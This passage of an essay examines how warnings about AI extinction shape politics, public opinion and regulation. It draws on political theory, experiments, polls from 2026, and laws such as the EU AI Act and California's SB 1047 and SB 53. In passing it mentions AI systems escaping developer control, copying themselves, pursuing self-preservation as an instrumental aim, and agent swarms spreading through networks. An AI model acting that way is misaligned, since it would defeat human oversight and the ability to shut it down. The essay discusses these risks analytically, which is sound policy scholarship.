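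Beck thought much of this politics would take place outside parliaments and parties, and he called it "sub-politics". He said its participants included individuals, citizens' groups, research institutions and technical experts inside companies. The AI debate has examples of nearly all of them. Coxon resigned, company employees published a joint statement, and residents campaigned against data centres. Workers who refuse to build a system, or towns that refuse a data centre, can affect AI before any legislature votes.

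Beck wanted experts, politicians, industrialists and citizens to meet in public forums and work out compromises. He hoped that people who doubted their own views would stop seeing one another as enemies. Mouffe objects that he says too little about power and profit. She thinks dialogue changes little when the participants have unequal power, as a factory's owner and its neighbours do.

The history of AI policy supports Mouffe's doubts. In 2024, Amodei treated uncertainty as a reason to put off detailed rules, while Huw Price treated it as a reason to investigate. Beck's questions are still more useful than Mouffe's theory to someone drafting a law, because the drafter has to specify who must prove what and who must pay.

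### When a threat licenses exceptional measures

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security through a process they called securitisation. A speaker presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. They called this a "securitising move", and the issue is securitised only if the audience accepts the claim.

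They called such threats "existential", but the word did not have to refer to human extinction. A threat to a state's independence could qualify.

At least two securitising moves, or claims that a threat justifies emergency measures, compete in the AI debate. People who warn of extinction want to protect humanity, and some of them ask for exceptional powers to stop or slow AI development. Others want to protect the United States from a Chinese victory, and some of them ask the government to set aside rules that would slow American companies. These measures conflict, so a government that accepted both claims would still have to choose between them.

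So far, warnings of extinction have had only limited success as securitising moves. Sanders called AI a national emergency, but he also introduced a bill, which is how democracies normally make rules. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted. Amodei's request for waivers from competition law is closer to an exceptional measure. Most of the other proposals, such as audits and liability, are ordinary regulation.

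Securitisation could also concentrate the market. A government that treats advanced AI as a security matter may share test results with only a few trusted companies. Smaller competitors would then find it harder to learn what the government considers safe or to challenge its decisions.

Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where people can argue about them openly. But they studied how people come to treat an issue as a threat and did not measure how large the threat was, so their theory can show that a warning is a request for exceptional powers but not that the request is unjustified.

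### Better reasoning or legitimate conflict

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whom Mouffe often criticises, thought free and reasoned discussion among everyone affected could produce a fair agreement. On his account, a person who makes a serious statement claims that it is true, sincere and right by norms the listeners can accept. A speaker who relies on authority, bargaining or a hidden aim is acting strategically rather than trying to reach an understanding.

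Applied to warnings of extinction, Habermas's test raises three difficulties:

- **Truth.** Some philosophers deny that a machine could have real intelligence, because they think intelligence belongs to living people who share a social world. But a machine can do damage without real intelligence.
- **Sincerity.** An executive who asks for regulation while his company lobbies to soften it invites suspicion, but listeners cannot observe his motives directly.
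- **Rightness.** Many of the people who would bear the costs, including low-paid data workers in poorer countries, have had little part in the discussion.

A follower of Habermas would try to correct these failures with better evidence, disclosure of interests and a wider range of participants. Mouffe would expect the conflict to continue afterwards, because people rank values differently and somebody has to end the discussion with a decision. She also thinks no public discussion can be free of power. But she offers little help in telling sound claims from false ones. A legislator still needs a reason not to base a law on a mistaken theory about biological weapons, even if the person who holds that theory has a right to speak.

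The choice between the two thinkers depends partly on what the disagreement is about. To examine this, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasons for each, from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models also filled in reasons that speakers had left unstated.

They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. On extinction, they found real disagreement in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. For each pair, they looked for the root disagreements, which are those that do not depend on any other disagreement. The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

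| Kind of claim | Extinction: share of reasons | Extinction: share of roots | Jobs: share of reasons | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on extinction were about causes and forecasts, and only about a ninth were about values. A small share concerned definitions. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually, leaving time for countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

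This supports Habermas's view, because research can in principle improve a forecast or test a claim about causes. Koçak and colleagues fear that this opportunity could disappear if today's disagreements harden into conflicts of identity.

The podcast leans towards science and technology, and the comparison is between optimists and pessimists, so the result is weak evidence about people who put present harms first. The software had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But the analysis used models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the last two companies are parties to the dispute.

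Values mattered more when the podcast's guests discussed what society owes to people AI harms. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. Values made up 33.4% of the disagreements about friendship with AI, more than the 25.6% expected from the arguments, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

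Habermas's approach suits the question of whether AI is likely to kill everyone, but Mouffe's better suits the question of what to do about it, because people who agree on the probability can still disagree about who should bear the burden of lowering it.

### Three manifestos and a false choice between two camps

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found that the camps describe the future in ways that leave less room for choice. They compared three texts: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms. They asked what future each text describes, who holds power in it, what role science plays and how much people can still change.

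| Text | What happens without a change of course | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI escapes human control and destroys humanity | An international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence |
| Andreessen | Regulation and pessimism bring stagnation | Free markets and faster technological progress |
| DAIR | AI reinforces existing inequality | Research led by the communities it affects, with the right to refuse a technology |

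Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which makes other policies look pointless. Andreessen also dismisses critics as Luddites or communists. This comes close to what Mouffe calls antagonism, because it gives readers a reason not to listen to them.

The charge of determinism is too strong for MIRI and DAIR, because both organisations ask people to act in the belief that action could change the outcome. A doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment is not claiming that death is inevitable. The more convincing criticism is that each text allows for too few remedies.

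Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend judging policies pragmatically, by their observable results. This would help with biased software, whose effects a regulator can measure and correct, but less with extinction, which nobody could observe and then correct. People would also have to decide which results count as success, so pragmatism still involves the political choice that Mouffe describes. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text for each camp and acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

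Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn against treating the debate as a contest between two groups, "ethics" and "safety". They draw on research about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on many issues line up with their membership of a single group. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype. It also removes the people who agree with each side on some questions and can explain each side to the other.

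Even the usual labels can cause disputes. Calling bias a "near-term" problem may suggest that the people who work on it are short-sighted, although bias could last for decades. Using "safety" only for extinction risks implies that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software is not a safety problem.

Bristow and colleagues find that people in the safety group think uncontrollable AI is much more likely than people in the ethics group do. The safety group's work tends to reflect concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics group gives more weight to people who are already disadvantaged. But both groups generally doubt that technology companies are committed to acting responsibly, worry about competitive pressure and support stronger regulation. A quarrel between them can therefore help a company that wants no regulation.

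This advice seems to conflict with Mouffe's, because she thinks politics needs clear groups and real alternatives. People can follow both if they divide differently on different questions. A campaigner might oppose Anthropic on open-weight models and support it on outside testing. The public would still have clear choices, and fewer people would see the other side as an enemy on every issue.

### What conflict requires of the AI industry

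Mouffe's theory gives a reason besides high prices to worry about market concentration. If one company made all the most capable models, it could largely decide what officials knew about them, and a government that depended on its services would find it hard to refuse the company's demands. With several developers, officials can compare test results and switch suppliers, and employees who object to one company's practices can work for another.

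Concentration could also narrow the range of opinions people meet when they use AI, since a model used by almost everyone could spread its maker's outlook to almost all of them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, a 2024 study that draws on Mouffe, questions whether any model can be politically neutral. The researchers thought questionnaires might be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use, so they asked models to describe well-known political figures in English and Chinese. How favourable the descriptions were varied with the language and with the region the model came from.

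Competition among several AI companies does not automatically create the kind of conflict Mouffe wants. She distinguishes an adversary from a competitor, who wants to take a rival's place without changing how power works. Altman and Elon Musk are Amodei's competitors, yet they quickly backed his proposals, and he declined to blame OpenAI alone for the Hugging Face attack.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index cannot measure this difference. A market of four equal companies scores 2,500 whether they oppose one another politically or all lobby for the same law. A market with a higher score might offer more political choice if it included a publicly owned developer, or one that published its models and its safety failures. Trade unions, courts and independent researchers can also challenge a company without competing in its market.

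Mouffe applies similar reasoning to countries, preferring a world with several centres of power to one that a single country dominates. For AI, that would count against leaving all advanced development to one American company or one international project. A supporter of agonism has to weigh the extra risk of accidents and races from having several developers against the danger of a power that nobody can oppose.

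### A catastrophe that would not wait

The most serious objection to Mouffe's theory is that a real catastrophe might happen before the debate is settled. The losing side in a parliament can accept defeat partly because it can campaign again, but after extinction there would be no next election. Yampolskiy's argument in the podcast data also relies on the point that an existential risk allows no second chance.

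Conflict does not necessarily prevent decisions, so the objection is weaker if it assumes otherwise. Mouffe wants people to decide without pretending that everyone agrees. A legislature can pass a law by a narrow majority in a few days, while waiting for consensus could take longer. Legislators may also find a decision easier to change later if they admit that they could have chosen differently.

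The objection is much stronger for events that unfold faster than a legislature can act. If a swarm of AI agents were spreading through computer networks, officials would not have time for a public debate before shutting down a data centre. They also cannot always wait for a visible emergency, because a company might train a dangerous model in secret or pass a point of no return without knowing it.

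A democracy can handle part of this problem by debating the rules for a shutdown before one is needed. A law could specify who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. A court could review the order soon afterwards, and the power could expire unless legislators renewed it. Legislators would still have to answer Beck's questions about who must prove the danger and who compensates a company if officials were wrong.

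Emergency powers can also end democratic conflict permanently if a government uses them to stay in power. Mouffe's theory therefore gives a reason to restrict both an AI system that nobody could switch off and an authority that nobody could remove. It provides no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be before a government should act without waiting for a vote.

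## Whether the warnings change what the public worries about and wants

Voters can press legislators to act long before anyone knows how likely a catastrophe is. Warnings can influence AI rules in this way only if they change what people fear or what they want governments to do. Researchers have tested this in experiments by giving people a warning to read and then asking for their opinions, which can show that the warning caused a change, but only among the participants. Pollsters have tracked opinion across whole countries, but polls can't show why it changed.

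### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 participants recruited online. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the others were American. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick the most convenient result afterwards.

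Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have. The third experiment used all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction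 headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
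| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass by luck even if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted p-values allow for this.

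The extinction headlines raised readers' worry about extinction by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. The effect was less certain on the ten-point scale.

Most ratings of present harms rose slightly or hardly changed, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted readers. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms too. The exception was in Study 2, where readers' ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. Those readers may have been comparing present harms with the end of humanity.

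The fall did not recur in Study 3. Averaging the two results gives a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance but could also be a small real effect. Hoes and Gilardi say in their title that the warnings do not distract, but in their results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which the data support.

Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In Study 3, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and thought present harms were more likely, but they expected both to have about the same impact.

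The experiments measured responses right after one short reading, so they cannot show what several years of warnings do. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any news about AI. The fieldwork also took place two years before the Hugging Face attack. The same headlines might now seem more believable, or they might have less effect on people who have already heard many similar warnings.

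The experiments have a more basic limit. They let participants rate both kinds of harm as serious, and they did not study editors, funders or legislators, who have to choose between the two because their space, money or time is limited.

### Experts and vivid stories

People who know a subject well may be harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts:

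- an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- a well-known warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk, for comparison.

Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers of Aschenbrenner's dramatic account reacted much like readers of the WIRED article, so the small shift may have had little to do with the warnings. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing.

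Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. About 90% of the people he emailed did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The survey is more informative about what experts already believed. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. An expert could consistently hold both views, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth studying.

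Among the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Experts who were familiar with the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, so the worry may have come first.

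Another way to make a warning more persuasive is to show people what the danger would mean for them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that does this. Each participant describes their life, and the system writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them. The participant then continues the story for about six minutes, with suggestions from the AI.

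They tested it on two subjects other than AI risk. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

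In both experiments, the personal story made the danger feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical participant given the personal story would feel closer to the danger than about 64 of 100 participants given the expert's story.

The effect on policy opinions varied much more by issue. Compared with the expert's story, the personal one raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, it had no significant effect on support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the effects differed because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years.

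Warnings about AI may have changed more minds in 2023, when the subject was new to most people, than they do now. A warning may also frighten people without changing their opinion about what the government should do.

Specific details helped some participants imagine the danger but gave others a reason to doubt the stories. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons both for liking the first story and for doubting it, and one participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Dario Amodei took the same risk when he wrote that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Readers can picture that more easily than "existential risk", but they may find the date or the damage absurd and dismiss the rest of his warning.

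Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy behind it. A frightening story about rogue agents might likewise leave readers not knowing which rule would have helped.

Both experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards, and writing about one's own life takes far more effort than reading the news, so an ordinary article probably has smaller effects.

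### What people want from regulation

If a pollster asks whether safety is important, nearly everyone says yes, and many of the same people say yes to innovation, so their answers don't show which matters more to them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

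Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- its aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would write it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

A computer chose the features at random. One pair might set a national safety rule written by technology firms against an international innovation rule written by governments. Someone who wanted both safety and government control would have to decide which mattered more. Because the features varied independently across a quarter of a million proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each added to a proposal's chance of winning.

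Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 percentage points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas of use, but it varied between countries, as did the other preferences.

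| Country | Preferred aim | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, weakly | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
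| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The small gap between governments and firms matters to critics who fear regulatory capture. Most people want safety, but they care much less about who writes the rules. A company that offered to write strict safety rules itself might therefore lose little public support.

About 39% of the experiment's participants failed a demanding attention check, although the results were much the same without them. A more important limitation for the dispute over the warnings is that "AI harms" could mean a lost job, a wrongful arrest or human extinction. People who fear any of these would choose safety, so the experiment cannot show which fear led to the choice.

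### How fear and political views alter those preferences

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who called it a risk had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did those who thought AI's effects were unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them badly. Seeing AI as a risk made less difference to views on who should write the rules or whether the rules should be international.

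Participants also rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation", averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, people who saw AI as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. But people in the middle scored about 0.2 points lower than those who saw an opportunity, so support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk.

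Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who already held different views; they did not randomly choose some people to make more afraid of AI. A person who distrusts new technology might both fear AI and want strict rules without having heard any warning. Still, the pattern suggests that a successful warning would probably make people want more safety, but would not make them much more likely to prefer government over industry.

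Left-wing and right-wing participants wanted much the same things. But wealthy, highly educated people in professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than people with none of those advantages, by about 8.5 percentage points. They also had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. Legislators and senior officials tend to come from the more advantaged group, so they may misjudge how much safety matters to voters.

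The finding about ideology conflicts with some earlier evidence. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. They found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on how people intended to vote and on whether they considered the EU's planned regulation adequate.

Both results may be right. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and people's answers to these do not always match their party loyalty. They also combined data from seven countries, so opposite patterns in different countries could cancel out. In the United States, political views now clearly affect how afraid people are.

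### What the polls of 2026 found

The best evidence of change over time comes from a question that the polling company YouGov has repeated. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might cause the end of humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but was 44% for conservatives.

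If the warnings and incidents had frightened everyone who heard of them, both groups should have become more worried. People may be adopting the views of politicians they trust. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, and Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. But some people may have changed how they describe their politics, and liberals may have become more suspicious of technology companies for other reasons. The comparison also spans three years, so it cannot separate the effect of the 2023 letters from that of the Hugging Face attack or the warnings of September 2026.

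Other polls show that the fear was widespread by the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published two days later, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. The last two articles may be about the same poll.

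Such figures depend heavily on the question. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, such as a house fire, so a question about concern will produce a higher number than one about whether AI will probably kill everyone. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, whose participants thought existential harm less likely than present harms.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the speed of AI development and the government's priorities. The table shows the results alongside the figures from YouGov and Quinnipiac.

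| Question | All adults | Political differences |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, 2026) | – | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% | – |
| Support independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | – |
| AI is developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times) | 64% | About three-quarters of Democrats, about half of Republicans |
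| "Extremely" or "very" important that the government keeps AI under human control (Los Angeles Times) | About 80% | Most people in both parties |
| "Extremely" or "very" important that the government protects workers (Los Angeles Times) | About 80% | Most people in both parties |

Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and 27% thought the speed was about right. The parties mostly agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they differ more over what they would give up for it. Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China very important, and Democrats were more likely to say the same of limiting environmental harm.

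Few people thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. Any politician could therefore still win the public's trust on AI, and a warning can still gain support on both sides as long as the public doesn't see AI as one party's issue.

According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not end it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Their preference for slower development is closer to Amodei's managed pace than to a full pause, and it is also compatible with Sanders's bill, which would ban superintelligence but not weaker AI.

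### Whether the two worries rise together

Many people worry about AI causing human extinction and about its other dangers at the same time. As many Americans want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says in the university's poll that Americans are significantly concerned about future AI threatening humans but much more worried about people using AI to hurt others. These results suggest that years of warnings about extinction have not pushed other dangers out of people's minds.

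But two worries can both be high without rising together. Fear of losing a job to AI may already have been common in 2023 and stayed the same while fear of extinction grew. YouGov's figures cover only fear of extinction, which rose only among liberals. Democrats are also more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental harm. If liberals and Democrats are largely the same people, the group whose fear of extinction grew still cares about at least one present harm.

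Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide the only direct evidence here of how warnings about existential risk from AI affect concern about its present harms. In Study 1, both concerns rose. In Study 3, the rise in concern about present harms was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' answers also showed that they treat existential and present risks as separate matters, rather than as one general fear of AI. A warning about extinction therefore seems to raise concern about extinction and leave concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

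Outside an experiment, worries about cybercrime and extinction could still rise together because of a shared cause, such as news of the Hugging Face attack.

A conjoint experiment could show which worries people put first, which separate ratings of each worry cannot do. Participants would choose between proposals, some aimed at preventing extinction and others at preventing fraud, bias or job loss. If people who had just read a warning gave up protection against present harms more often than people who had not, the warning would have distracted them from those harms, even if they still rated them as serious.

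## Whether the warnings have changed what governments regulate

Governments have passed many AI laws since the warnings of 2023, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings caused them. Better evidence comes from who drafted a law, which danger its text names, and what its supporters and opponents said at the time.

### A European speech and a British summit

In her speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen used the extinction warning to support the AI Act, a binding law that the EU had been negotiating for two years. The warning and her praise for voluntary rules were further apart in the speech than Kayser-Bril suggests. Between them, she urged Parliament to adopt the Act as soon as possible, proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers (von der Leyen, 2023).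 She wanted companies to promise voluntarily to follow the Act's principles before it took legal effect.

In the same speech she promised to start cutting companies' reporting duties by 25%, and said she had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on competitiveness. Kayser-Bril connects her later efforts to weaken the Act with the extinction story, but those efforts fit her concern about competitiveness at least as well.

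Seven weeks after the speech, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no threshold and created no legal duty. Leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the summit commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

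The warnings clearly influenced the summit's agenda, but other concerns still got attention. The AI Now Institute recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave in London during the summit. She called existential threats profound and then turned to "threats that are currently causing harm", such as discriminatory and inaccurate AI systems.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

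The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without special duties for general-purpose models. EU member states asked for such duties in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT and months before the pause letter, so the 2023 warnings did not start that discussion. But negotiators agreed on the strictest duties, for models with "systemic risk", in December 2023, when the warnings were still recent.

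The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act's preamble mentions catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves, as well as present harms such as bias and false information.

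Bareis and colleagues note that in 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the Act's code of practice, which explains how companies can comply. This is better evidence of influence than the speech, because the drafting groups decided which dangers companies should look for. Under the finished code, developers should assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

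### How one California bill failed and another passed

The link between warnings and legislation is easiest to trace in California. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft the state's SB 1047, according to Bareis and colleagues. They quote its concern with catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train. It also covered versions that another developer had spent at least $10 million adapting (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, partly by making developers liable (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It would also have required developers to be able to switch off models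 under their control (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

OpenAI opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first opposed it, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this". AI Now criticises Anthropic for wavering. It also notes that eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor, a fellow Democrat, with concerns that the bill might harm innovation in California.

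Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, when the legislature passed the bill.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only large models, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous and the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. People who put present harms first make a similar argument, and Newsom used it against a bill about future harms. In a press release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's political arm called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

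Newsom then asked a group of experts for other options. The policy analyst Lam Tran explains in *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) that the group's recommendations shaped a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill's examples include a model that escapes its developer's control.

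California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Developers do not need permission to release a model, and the bill dropped the requirement that they be able to shut one down. Anthropic supported SB 53, while other major companies opposed it. Tran calls it a compromise that also gave something to people worried about present harms and to supporters of faster development, because it set up a fund for public computing power.

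The warnings therefore contributed to a law, SB 53, but it was much weaker than the campaigners first wanted. Leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law partly fits the suspicion that they want to turn their existing practices into law. But most of them opposed it, which is evidence against that suspicion.

### New York, private certification and the White House accord

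New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version, but both said they would prefer a federal law.

Another approach relies on private certification. A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their models as safe. AI Now calls this a "legal shield" and describes it as self-certification, although developers would not have certified their own models. The private bodies might still have been lenient to win developers' business. A related bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct.

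The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord came 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown and about two weeks after Trump rejected one. The warnings may have pushed Trump to act, or the companies may have hoped a voluntary promise would make a law seem unnecessary.

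| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice; Meta refused |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Adopt safeguards, be able to switch models off, accept liability | OpenAI against; Anthropic hesitant |
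| SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic in favour; other major companies against |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety practices, report incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of the signed version |
| White House accord (2026) | The six companies that signed | Internal controls and outside auditors, all voluntary | Signed by all six |

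The binding laws in the table mostly require large developers to test, publish and report. None requires developers to have a licence to build a model, which is the requirement that critics of regulatory capture fear most.

### Laws on present harms from the same years

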